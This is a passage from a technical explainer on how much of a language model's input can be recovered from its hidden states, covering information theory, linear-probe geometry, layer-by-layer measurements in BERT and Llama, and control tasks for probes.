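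Finite precision also limits how much text one vector can identify. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so in bf16, the 16-bit number format that most models run in, it has at most 65,536 bits. Specifying one of the model's 128,256 tokens takes about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,860 tokens, there are therefore more possible prompts than possible hidden states, and some prompts must share a hidden state. The model accepts prompts more than thirty times that long. Most possible prompts are gibberish, though, and ordinary English needs far fewer bits per token. The limit also doesn't apply to a decoder that receives a hidden state from every position.

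Near-collisions can occur in much shorter prompts. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that if position information fades with distance, the two final hidden states become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. In Gemma 7B, the difference approached machine precision after about 50 repeated digits. It shrank more slowly with varied digits, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the hidden states well apart.

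Adding a start marker to the "a a" example shows roughly why. A head that attends equally to the marker and n copies of "a" gives the marker a weight of 1/(n + 1), and one more copy reduces this to 1/(n + 2). At n = 50 these weights differ by about 0.0004, but neighbouring bf16 numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so rounding can erase the difference. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that attention can avoid the collapse if it can give most tokens a weight of exactly zero.

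The result is consistent with the injectivity theorem, which implies only that the distance isn't zero. A decoder loses the number of copies, which matters for sequence recovery but not for same-position recovery, since both sequences end in the same token.

Same-position recovery is more likely to fail when two tokens have nearly the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues note that identical embeddings would guarantee collisions but would take deliberate engineering. *TIDE* (2026) describes a milder form of this problem that arises in ordinary training. Rare tokens receive few updates, so their embeddings stay short and noisy. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, on average over 250 template sentences, the hidden states of some token pairs stayed close until the last few layers.

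### Mutual information and usable information

Information theory can express the difference between what a hidden state determines and what a decoder can read. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits needed to identify a token T. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the number still needed once we know the hidden state R. Mutual information is the difference:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

In an injective model, the activations R determine the input tokens T, so H(T | R) is zero and the mutual information between T and R equals H(T). This is true at every layer, with or without training.

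The data processing inequality, which limits what later layers can contain, states that for any function f,

I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

If f is injective, the two sides are equal. The inequality applies to all of a layer's hidden states taken together, so a single position can still gain information from other positions through attention.

Pimentel and colleagues reasoned that if all hidden states are distinct, BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about a word's grammatical role as the sentence does. Measuring the amount of information therefore can't show what BERT has contributed. They concluded that the field needed a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

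Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had published such a definition two months earlier in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They begin with the example of an intercepted encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, the message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. But it's useless to anyone without that computation.

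Their definition fixes a family Q of allowed decoders. Each decoder q assigns a probability to every token, and the family's conditional entropy is the lowest average cross-entropy that any member achieves:

H_Q(T | R) = min over q in Q of the average of −log q(T | R)

Usable information is the improvement over the best the family can do without the hidden state:

I_Q(R → T) = H_Q(T) − H_Q(T | R)

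If the decoder family Q contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If Q contains only linear probes with a softmax, H_Q(T) is the entropy of the token frequencies, and usable information is that entropy minus the best linear probe's cross-entropy. Usable information is at least as high for an MLP family that includes the linear probes. The same hidden state can therefore have different amounts of usable information for linear and MLP probes, and both amounts are correct.

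Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Decrypting a message makes its contents usable, and Alain and Bengio's linear probes improved with depth for the same reason. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't break the data processing inequality, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use.

Researchers have to estimate usable information from a finite sample, and Xu and colleagues bound the error of this estimate. The bound typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, and it grows with the probe family's ability to fit random noise. A larger probe may thus be able to use more information but give a less reliable estimate of it. Training may also fail to find the best probe in the family, in which case the measured value is too low.

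A privacy experiment shows how much usable information can differ between decoders. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026), Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh considered a model split between a user's device and a server after the fourth layer. Small trained modules called adapters alter the hidden states to stop the server from recovering the prompt. Some adapters add a correction δ(h) to the hidden state h. If δ(h) changes more slowly than h does, the map from h to h + δ(h) is injective and leaves the mutual information unchanged. Training such adapters against one decoder reduced that decoder's accuracy to about 50%, but a new decoder trained on the altered hidden states recovered more than 85% of tokens.

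Noorbakhsh and colleagues then replaced the hidden state with a version passed through a bottleneck of 256 to 1,024 numbers, which they argue removes information. This reduced recovery, but their bound doesn't imply that any token information is gone. At 16 bits each, 256 numbers hold 4,096 bits, and identifying a token takes about 15 bits. A typical projection to 256 dimensions also keeps a finite set of vectors distinct, for much the same reason that random weights do. The defence probably worked by reducing usable information.

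### From a recovery rate to a number of bits

A probe's held-out cross-entropy gives a lower bound on mutual information:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy

The bound holds for any probe, and a better probe makes it tighter, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best probe available, whatever its size.

If a paper reports only accuracy, we can use Fano's inequality. Suppose a decoder chooses among V tokens and is wrong a fraction e of the time. The remaining uncertainty is at most

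H(T | R) ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(V − 1)

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The first term covers whether the guess is right. The second covers which of the other V − 1 tokens is correct when the guess is wrong.

If a probe has 90% accuracy over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the uncertainty left after its guess is at most 0.47 + 1.50 = 1.97 bits. If token frequencies again follow Zipf's law, their entropy is about 10.5 bits, so the hidden state contains at least 8.6 bits about the token, or 81% of the total. If all tokens were equally common, the entropy would be 15.0 bits and the hidden state would contain at least 13.0 bits about the token.

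The assumed token distribution matters even more at low accuracy. Noorbakhsh and colleagues use Fano's inequality in the other direction, to limit how many tokens any attacker can recover. They bound average accuracy by (I + 1)/log V, where I is the information about each token and V is the vocabulary size. With no information and 32,000 tokens, the limit is 6.7%. But under Zipf's law, always guessing the most common token is right 9.1% of the time, so the bound as they state it requires tokens to be about equally common.

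If the model is injective, we already know that the mutual information is 10.5 bits, so a lower bound of 8.6 bits adds nothing. The probe does show that at least 8.6 bits are usable, meaning that a decoder of this kind can extract them. Some of those bits may come from the preceding words, which also leave traces in the hidden state and help predict the token.

### Why a linear decoder can read a faint trace

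The estimates below are original calculations from a simplified model, not published measurements. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of a trace of the token and everything else:

h = a·u + n

Here u is the token's vector, scaled to length 1, and a is the strength of the trace. The rest, n, is random noise of length r, spread evenly over all d directions. The vectors for different tokens point in unrelated directions, so they are nearly perpendicular when d is large. The decoder scores each token v as uᵥ · h, the component of h along that token's vector.

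The correct token scores a plus some noise, and every other token scores only noise. Because the noise is spread over d directions, the amount along any one of them is typically just r/√d. At a width of 4,096, that is r/64. With many wrong tokens, a few will score unusually high by luck, and the largest of V such scores is about √(2 ln V) times the typical one. The correct token therefore starts to win when

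a/r ≈ √(2 ln V / d)

This is 0.07 for Llama-2-7b (V = 32,000, d = 4,096) and 0.16 for BERT-base (V = 30,522, d = 768). For BERT, it drops to 0.10 if the decoder chooses among only 58 candidates, as in Brunner and colleagues' average input.

At the threshold, the decoder is right about two times in three. Small changes around it have a large effect, as these estimates for Llama-2-7b's sizes show:

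| a/r | Trace's share of the squared length | Tokens recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 0.07 | 0.5% | 63% |
| 0.09 | 0.8% | 94% |
| 0.11 | 1.2% | over 99% |

A linear decoder can recover 94% of tokens even when the token's own vector accounts for less than 1% of the hidden state's squared length. Recovery can be near 100% whether that share is 2% or 90%, so a high recovery rate doesn't show how large the share is. If the share fell steadily with depth, recovery would stay near 100% for many layers and then drop sharply.

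The same steepness explains why the candidate set matters so much. At BERT's width and a/r = 0.13, the decoder would pick the correct token about 88% of the time from 58 candidates, but only about 31% from the full vocabulary.

In a transformer, we can think of a as the length of the original embedding and r as the length of the sum of all the layers' updates. At a width of 4,096, a linear decoder would still recover about two in three tokens when r was 14 times a. If each of 32 layers added an update as long as the embedding, in an unrelated direction, r would be only √32, or about 5.7, times a, and the decoder would recover essentially every token.

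None of this depends on training, so high linear recovery is roughly what we should expect from a network that keeps adding vectors to its input. A fall in recovery would need an explanation. The updates might become much longer than the embedding; von Strauss found that hidden states grow with depth, often sharply in the last layers. Some components might also cancel the embedding, as Elhage and colleagues suspected.

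The calculation also extends to several tokens in one vector. If a hidden state is the sum of k token vectors of equal length, the other tokens act as noise of length about √k for whichever one we want to read. Setting a/r to 1/√k gives a limit of

k ≈ d / (2 ln V)

This limit is about 200 tokens at width 4,096 with V = 32,000, and 37 for BERT-base. Requiring each token in the sum to outscore every absent token 95% of the time lowers the limit at width 4,096 to about 120. A plain sum doesn't record word order, but a model could encode it by applying a different rotation to the token vectors at each distance back in the text. A separate linear probe for each distance, like those Feucht and colleagues trained, could then read the token at that distance. It is therefore geometrically possible for even a linear decoder to recover neighbouring tokens from a single vector with high accuracy, if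 attention has moved their information there.

### How real hidden states differ

Real hidden states are far from isotropic, and *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* found that the differences between prompts are much larger in some directions than in others. This often helps a trained decoder, because if most of the noise lies in a few directions, the decoder can learn to give them little weight. For a fixed total amount of noise, recovery is hardest on average when the noise is spread evenly, as long as the token vectors don't favour the noisy directions.

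A decoder that can't adjust its weights gets no such benefit. The same paper tested this with noise that a defender adds deliberately. In Mistral-7B, noise in 128 chosen directions reduced the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour search among 500 prompts to 7%, while a search that accounted for the shape of the noise reached 100%. Brunner and colleagues' nearest-neighbour baseline could therefore miss information that their trained linear map can recover.

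Other differences make recovery harder. Not all token vectors are nearly perpendicular. Those for "dog" and "dogs", for example, are likely to be similar. At a width of 4,096, distinguishing two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 with 95% accuracy takes an a/r of about 0.12, which is more than the decoder needs to distinguish the right token from 32,000 unrelated ones. The pairs that *TIDE* describes would need an even higher ratio.

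The noise can also point towards a particular wrong token, because the layers build up a prediction of the next token. At "bit", for instance, the hidden state may contain a component for "the" that grows from layer to layer. Such a component can make the decoder choose the wrong token even when random noise of the same length would be harmless. A trained map can remove it only if the model represents predicted tokens and input tokens in different directions.

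Because of these differences, the thresholds can't predict a particular model's recovery rate, so the strength of the trace has to be measured. The direction of the trace also matters. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* compared the directions that separate prompts with the directions in which small changes most affect the model's predictions. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, five models scored between 0.33 and 0.77. Some of what a decoder reads may therefore lie in directions that have little effect on the model's output.

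## Measurements in trained models, layer by layer

In most published measurements, token recovery is close to complete in the first layers of a trained model and falls with depth. The results differ on how far recovery falls, whether it rises again, and which tokens the drop affects most. Some of these differences come from the models and others from the decoders, but the two sources are hard to separate because few papers vary one while holding the other fixed.

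### BERT

Brunner and colleagues made one of the earliest measurements to test an assumption that other researchers already relied on. Researchers who drew attention weights as lines between words, for example, assumed that the hidden state at "bit" still represented "bit" several layers up. Brunner's team ran 408 sentence pairs (21,723 tokens) through BERT-base and trained a separate decoder for each of its 12 layers.

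Looking up the nearest input vector, which requires no training, worked well up to layer 4, but its accuracy fell steadily in later layers. A trained linear map did much better and still recovered 93% of tokens at the last layer. An MLP trained with the same cosine loss performed almost identically, so a nonlinear decoder had little benefit with this much training data.

The task was easier than it sounds because the candidate set was small and position may have offered a shortcut, as described above. The target for each token was the sum of three vectors, which represented the token, its position, and which of the two sentences it belonged to. Since tokens stay identifiable long after BERT has discarded much of its position information, Brunner and colleagues concluded that BERT doesn't rely on position alone. But position could still have helped the decoder. If a hidden state still placed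 its token to within five positions either way, the decoder would have at most 11 candidates instead of an average of 58.

Each map was also tested on layers it had not been trained on. The map from layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12. The map from layer 12 recovered 94% at its own layer and did better at almost every step back towards the input. This makes sense if each layer mostly adds to what is already there. The directions that identify a token at layer 12 were probably present in earlier layers too, whereas a map trained on layer 1 can also use directions that later layers overwrite. Despite their extra capacity, MLPs only matched linear maps on the layers they were trained on, and they transferred less well to other layers, probably because they overfitted to their own.

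### How much of a hidden state comes from its own token

A recovery rate of 93% might suggest that the hidden state at the last layer is still mostly about its own token. Brunner and colleagues tested this with gradients, which measure how far a hidden state moves when an input vector changes slightly. They defined the contribution of input token i to the hidden state at position j as

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂hⱼ/∂xₖ‖

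where xᵢ is the input vector at position i, hⱼ is the hidden state, and the sum runs over all the input tokens. The contributions to one hidden state therefore add up to 100%.

The median contribution of a token to its own hidden state was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the first three layers, each token always contributed more to its own hidden state than any other token did. In the last two, another token contributed more at 30% of positions. The linear decoder failed on only about 7% of tokens at the last layer, so it must have recovered at least about 23% of all tokens from hidden states to which another token contributed more.

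The two results are compatible because a linear decoder can recover a token from a small contribution, and 10.7% is about six times the 1.7% that each of the 58 tokens would have if all contributed equally. The measure also overstates the context's combined effect, because it adds up the sizes of the other tokens' effects as if they all pointed the same way. If the other 57 tokens had equal effects in unrelated directions, their combined effect would have a length of 89.3%/√57, or about 12%, and the token's own effect would be about nine-tenths as long. The threshold for 58 candidates in the simplified model above was about one-tenth. Unequal effects would lower the ratio, but only to 0.12 even if one other token accounted for the entire remainder.

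This is only a rough estimate, because gradients describe the effect of small changes and swapping one token for another is a large change. But it shows why high recovery and heavy mixing can occur together.

### Token erasure in Llama

Feucht and colleagues' linear probes for Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b had a harder task because they chose from the full vocabulary. The researchers also probed for neighbouring tokens to learn what the hidden state at the last token of a name contains. Earlier research had found that models gather facts about a subject at its last token, so the hidden state at "Wars" in "Star Wars" might also contain "Star".

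Feucht and colleagues trained the probes on ordinary text from the Pile and tested them on CounterFact, a set of factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". They kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. At the last token of each subject, the probes' accuracy in recovering that token and the ones before it dropped sharply in the early layers, the opposite of what they expected. Other tokens in the same prompts showed no such drop. They called this effect token erasure.

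The same thing happened at the last tokens of names in Wikipedia articles and of words that the tokenizer splits, such as "intermittent". On unseen Pile text as a whole, accuracy for current and previous tokens declined gradually, while accuracy for the next token rose. An average curve can therefore look smooth even though accuracy for some tokens changes much more steeply.

The drop in recovery was much smaller for the first and middle tokens of a name than for the last. When the subject was a single token, the probes recovered the token before it nearly 100% of the time. Erasure therefore seems to occur when the model reaches the end of a group of tokens that belong together, rather than whenever it encounters a name.

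The probes themselves could have caused such a drop if their training text contained too few names. Feucht and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt this for Llama-2-7b. First, probes trained on too few names should also have failed on first and middle tokens. Second, the median number of times a test sequence occurred in the training text was zero for both subjects and non-subjects, and the drop remained after they removed the few non-subject sequences that occurred often.

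These checks make a simple shortage of names unlikely, but the probes may still have fit names poorly because each minimised its average loss over ordinary text. If "Wars" at the end of a film title has a different kind of hidden state from "wars" in general, the probe would fit the more common kind and do badly on the other. A linear probe trained only on the last tokens of names might still succeed. This objection is weaker for split words, because a fragment such as "astern" nearly always ends a longer word in both training and testing.

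Feucht and colleagues then used the drop to search for groups of tokens that the model treats as units. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, they calculated

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

δ(t, i) is the drop from layer 1 to layer 9 in the probability that the probe at position t gives to the correct token at position t + i. The sum covers every position t in the sequence and the offsets i = −2 and −1. It adds δ(t, i) if the token at t + i is in the sequence and subtracts it otherwise.

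On 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of which were split words or names. For Llama-3-8b it found about 900, and only 5% were split words or names, although others were plausible phrases such as "gold medalists". For both models, it found less than 2% of all the split words and names in the text, partly because it kept only sequences that occurred more than once. Still, the drop seems to be much clearer on average than in individual cases.

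### What remains after erasure

Feucht and colleagues write on their poster that token information "disappears from certain hidden states", but on their project page they describe it as "less recoverable". The second wording is safer because different texts almost certainly produce different hidden states, so the hidden state at "Wars" still determines both "Wars" and "Star". The tokens become less linearly accessible, meaning that a linear probe can read them less well.

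Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *From Tokens to Words*. They present evidence that models combine the pieces of a word into a whole-word representation at its last token, mainly in the early and middle layers. Models did this even when the word contained a typo or was split arbitrarily, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". When the researchers fed the resulting hidden state back into the model as an input, the model could treat it as the complete word, even if the word was not in its vocabulary.

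A change of this kind would make it hard for a linear probe to recover the token. Llama-2-7b splits "Hawaii" into "Hawai" and "i", and the token "i" also ends many unrelated words. In the first layers, the hidden states at these "i" tokens should be similar. Once the model has combined the pieces of "Hawaii", the hidden state at its "i" may be closer to the hidden states for other islands than to those at any other "i". In that case, no single direction separates every "i" from every other token. A decoder could still recover the token if it could identify the word as "Hawaii" and had learned how the tokenizer splits it.

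*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* reports that when the input consisted of single characters, hidden states could be matched, through the embedding matrix, to whole-word tokens that were not in the input. Between 51.1% and 96.8% of these tokens were recoverable, depending on the model and dataset. If the hidden state at the "g" of "d", "o", "g" decodes to "dog", a test that expects the input token at that position counts it as an error, even though the decoder has arguably read the hidden state correctly.

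A decoder that uses the model itself can recover many complete names from the hidden state at the name's last token. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) inserted this hidden state into the model in place of an input vector, along with a learned vector that prompts the model to write out the name. In news text where names had a median length of three tokens, the best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, without access to the surrounding text. When the researchers trained the method on random three-token sequences instead, it reproduced only 9%.

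The decoder's results are nearly the reverse of those for linear probes. It did best on hidden states from the middle layers, past the point where names in Llama become hard to recover with linear probes, and it did far worse on sequences that were not names. This suggests that the hidden state represents the name as a unit, which the model can then spell out.

The comparison is loose, because Morand and colleagues used Pythia and Phi models rather than Llama and required every token to be correct. Their decoder could also have completed some famous names from a fragment. How often a name occurred in the Pile mattered more than its length, which fits either explanation. When the decoder could copy from the original text, its best score rose to 93%. Morand and colleagues concluded that models do not in general store the whole name at its last token. Like "disappears", that conclusion goes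 too far, because the failures show only that this decoder couldn't read the whole name.

### A dip in the middle layers

In more recent models, the middle layers can be harder to decode than later ones. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two sentence-embedding models, using a linear map and a lookup over the whole embedding matrix. Token recovery was high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle of the network. It then rose partway back before falling again near the end.

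The paper compared these results with a test of whether shared words distort similarity. Each item has an original sentence, such as "Justin Fleming was originally from", a paraphrase, "Justin Fleming was native to", and a distractor, "Andrew Durante is originally from". A layer passes if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Failures were most common in the middle layers, where the probes also did worst at recovering tokens. A low recovery rate therefore doesn't show that the input words have stopped having an influence.

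One likely reason is that the two tests require different amounts of detail. The probe must choose one token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000, but two sentences can be close together because of something much less specific, such as a shared phrase pattern.

The geometry of the hidden states may also matter. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found that one direction accounts for at least 90% of the variance in a middle layer of GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Distances in such a layer mostly reflect that direction, but a trained probe can ignore it. But it took about 2,000 directions to reach 90% in Llama-3.1-8B, so this is unlikely to explain the result for every model.

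*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* found little sign that a model represents meaning better in the layers where it retains less information about exact words. Scores on standard tests of sentence embeddings, including classification and retrieval, also dipped in the middle layers and improved later.

The paper also found that shared words affect what models output. After a fact stored in a model's weights was edited, the top prediction changed for 56.6% of unrelated prompts that shared many words with the edited one, compared with 49.3% of prompts with little overlap. The experiment didn't isolate particular layers, so it can't show that the weakly decodable traces in the middle layers caused the difference.

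### Neighbouring tokens

Decoders recover neighbouring tokens much less reliably than the token at the same position. In BERT, Brunner and colleagues found that accuracy fell with depth and with distance, up to three tokens away. It also differed between left and right neighbours, even though BERT processes text in both directions.

Some of this accuracy could come from guessing. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, designed their test to prevent this. They generated five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and used word vectors that ignore context to check that no other word revealed the target. They then tested whether an MLP could identify the target among 30 candidates from the final-layer hidden state at each position. The models were BERT, the original GPT, and ELMo, an older recurrent model.

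Accuracy was far above chance but well below 100%. GPT reads from left to right, so its accuracy was at chance before the target appeared. General features of the target were easier to recover than its identity. For instance, the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural) could often be recovered almost perfectly from other words. A hidden state at "questioned" can therefore show that the subject is singular without showing that it is "lawyer". In GPT's final hidden state at the object noun, the subject's features were even easier to recover than the object's own.

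A more recent test with linear probes, in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), had better results. For simple sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, the probes identified all three words with high accuracy from a language model's last-layer hidden state at the full stop.

The paper also built such probes from a tensor product representation, which combines each word's vector with a vector for its role and adds up the results. Like the rotations described above, this lets the sum record which word goes where. Klafka and Ettinger thought a stronger classifier might improve their scores. Simpler probes succeeded here, so the models, sentences or training data may matter more than the classifier's strength, although we can't learn much from either test about recovering long texts.

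### Comparing the curves

The main same-position measurements used quite different decoders. Li and Subramani's decoder predicts a word's lemma, or dictionary form, so "walk" is the correct answer for both "walk" and "walked".

| Measurement | Models | Decoder and candidates | Change with depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brunner and colleagues | BERT-base | Linear map and lookup, about 58 tokens from the same input | Declines slowly, to 93% at the last layer |
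| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b | Linear softmax, full vocabulary | Gradual decline on ordinary text, sharp early drop at the end of names and split words |
| *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, two embedding models | Linear map and lookup, full vocabulary | Lowest in the middle, partial recovery, another fall near the end |
| Li and Subramani | 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 | Linear regression, thousands of lemmas | Declines, by very different amounts |
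| *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* | Three six-layer transformers | Clusters of hidden states, 1,000 common tokens | Depends on the training objective |

The strongest evidence that the models themselves differ comes from *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. It compared models with the same architecture, training data and initial weights but different objectives: predicting the next token, restoring masked tokens as BERT does, and translating. The researchers grouped 5 million hidden states into 10,000 clusters and calculated how much each cluster revealed about the input token, without training a probe.

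Measured information about the input token fell steadily across layers in the next-token model, fell much less in the translation model, and recovered in the late layers of the masked model. A second method gave nearly the same curves. For a hidden state at a word such as "is", it counted how many of the most similar hidden states also belonged to "is" rather than to words like "are" or "was". Since the measurement was the same for every model, the training objectives must account for the different shapes. Only the masked model has to output the original token, so its training favors rebuilding that token's identity. The falls don't contradict injectivity, because sorting hidden states into clusters to measure this information discards most of their detail.

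The objective therefore probably explains part of the gap between BERT's 93% and the lower recovery in Llama's later layers, but BERT's much smaller candidate set must explain some of it too. Separating the two effects would require running a full-vocabulary probe on BERT or limiting the candidates for Llama's probes to tokens in the same text.

Li and Subramani used the same type of probe on all their models and still found large differences in accuracy. Linear accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-Large, a successor to BERT, but stayed relatively high in Pythia-6.9B. DeBERTa-v3 is trained to detect replaced tokens rather than restore them, so rebuilding each token in its last layers may be less useful. But Pythia-6.9B's hidden states are also four times as wide, so its linear probe has four times as many weights. Some of its higher accuracy could therefore come from the probe.

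The paper's comparison of linear and MLP probes is harder to use. It reports in one place that MLPs were more accurate for lemmas, and in another that linear probes were more accurate by 20 to 50 percentage points. The MLP also had only 64 hidden units, so it had to compress each hidden state into 64 numbers before choosing among thousands of lemmas. Although nonlinear, it was more restricted than the linear probe in this respect. These results can't establish the paper's conclusion that later layers store words in an increasingly nonlinear form.

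Comparing checkpoints of one model avoids the problem of width, because the probe has the same form and the same number of weights each time. In both OLMo 2 and Pythia, lemma accuracy peaked early in training and then slowly declined. This decline must reflect changes in the hidden states that made lemmas somewhat harder for the probe to recover.

It is less clear why *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* found a dip in the middle layers while Feucht and colleagues found a gradual decline on ordinary text. The two studies used different models and different decoders. The first used embedding lookup, and the second used a separate row of weights for each token.

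Late layers prepare the hidden state for the output vocabulary. In models that use the same matrix for input and output embeddings, such as Gemma 3, this could bring hidden states closer to the geometry that the lookup depends on. The lookup would then recover tokens more accurately from late layers than from middle ones, even if a probe with separate rows did not. But Li and Subramani saw a similar dip and partial rebound in the outputs of attention heads, using a decoder without a lookup. Training both kinds of probe on the same hidden states would show how much of the dip comes from the models.

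## Control tasks and the dispute over how strong a probe should be

Different decoders can give different recovery rates on the same hidden states, so any score depends partly on the decoder. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed estimating the decoder's contribution by testing how well the same probe learns meaningless labels. This control task is now a standard check in probing research, but when applied directly to token recovery, it gives the same result for the most common kind of probe regardless of what the model represents.

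### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang worked with part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads the hidden state at a word and outputs one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary. If they drew the past-tense verb tag for "dog", that was the right answer for every occurrence of "dog", whatever the sentence. The model can't have learned these tags, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them during its own training. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

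They trained the probes on the first layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 English sentences. The table shows some of their results, in percent. The MLPs have one hidden layer, with 1,000 units unless the table gives another number.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, dropout of 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
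| MLP, dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the MLP are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the MLP learned the random tags nearly as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe also memorised many random tags, getting them right for 71% of the words in the text with only about 46,000 weights.

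Several limits on capacity raised the MLP's selectivity while barely lowering its accuracy on the real task. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units worked, as did weight decay, which penalises large weights. Training on only 10% or 1% of the sentences also helped, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of random tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but while it raised the linear probe's selectivity, it slightly lowered the MLP's. Stopping training early had little effect on tagging.

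A real task can be harder to learn than a random one. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. For the control task, they randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules, which attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7.

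Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower in the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes use it as a shortcut to the tag.

The control task is itself a rough test of token recovery, because a probe must identify a word as "dog" before it can look up the random tag for "dog". Subtracting selectivity from accuracy on the real task gives the control accuracy. For the linear probe, this is 75.7% on an untrained network that runs on ELMo's word vectors, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. For the MLP, the figures are 95.5%, 92.8% and 88.2%. Word identity gets harder to read with depth, as in most token-recovery measurements.

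### When the label is the token itself

Token recovery has no lookup step, because identifying the token is the whole task. The closest equivalent of a control task is to relabel the tokens with a random permutation π, so that the correct answer at every "dog" might be "plasma".

A softmax probe with a free row for each token can absorb any such shuffle. If it scores token v as uᵥ · h + cᵥ on the real task, it can move that row and constant to the new name:

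score of π(v) = uᵥ · h + cᵥ

Reordering the rows leaves the loss unchanged. Training will find the reordered rows as easily as the original ones, provided the starting weights and regularisation treat all rows alike. Real and control accuracy are therefore equal, apart from chance differences between runs, and selectivity is zero by construction. This holds for a full-size linear probe, a rank-10 one, and an MLP that ends in a softmax, whose last-layer rows can be reordered in the same way. So a selectivity of zero is not evidence that these probes memorised anything.

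*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists control-task baselines first among its standards for probing studies. Someone who followed that advice with a free-row token probe could easily misread the result, since low selectivity normally suggests that the probe's accuracy reflects what the probe learned rather than what the activations encode.

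The control is more useful for a probe that applies a d-by-d matrix W and then looks up the result in the embedding matrix. The rows of the embedding matrix are fixed, so this probe can't reorder them. A tiny example shows the difference. Suppose that a model has four tokens and two-dimensional vectors, and that each hidden state simply equals the token's embedding:

- dog = (1, 0)
- bit = (0, 1)
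- the = (−1, 0)
- man = (0, −1)

The control swaps the names of "dog" and "bit" and leaves the other two tokens unchanged. A free-row probe can use the four embeddings as its rows and recover every real token. Exchanging the rows for "dog" and "bit" lets it recover all four under the new names too, so its selectivity is zero.

The lookup probe recovers all four real tokens if W is the identity matrix. To handle the swap, W would have to send (1, 0) towards (0, 1). But a linear map sends opposite inputs to opposite outputs, so W would also send (−1, 0) towards (0, −1), which is "man", when the right answer is still "the". After the swap, the probe gets at most two of the four tokens right with any W, so its selectivity is 50 points. Adding a constant to the map lets it get a third token right, but never all four. W can handle 8 of the 24 possible orderings by rotating or reflecting the plane,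 because those 8 keep opposite tokens opposite.

### How much a lookup probe can memorise

When the vocabulary size V is no larger than the width d, and the embeddings are linearly independent, every shuffle has a W that carries it out exactly. When V is larger than d, this is generally impossible, but the probe only has to rank the right token first, and an inexact map can often do that. The estimates below are original calculations, not published measurements. They use the simplified model from the theory section, in which a hidden state is a token trace of length a plus random noise of length r.

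A simple way to store a shuffle is to add up one association for each token:

W = Σᵥ e_π(v) eᵥᵀ

Each term turns the embedding of v into the embedding of its new name. The V associations interfere with each other a little, and the sum also amplifies the noise by a factor of about √(1 + V/d) compared with the real task, for which W can be the identity. At Llama-2-7b's sizes (V = 32,000, d = 4,096) the factor is about 3, with these results:

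| a/r | Real tokens recovered | Shuffled tokens recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 98% | 3% |
| 0.2 | over 99% | about 50% |
| 0.3 | over 99% | 97% |

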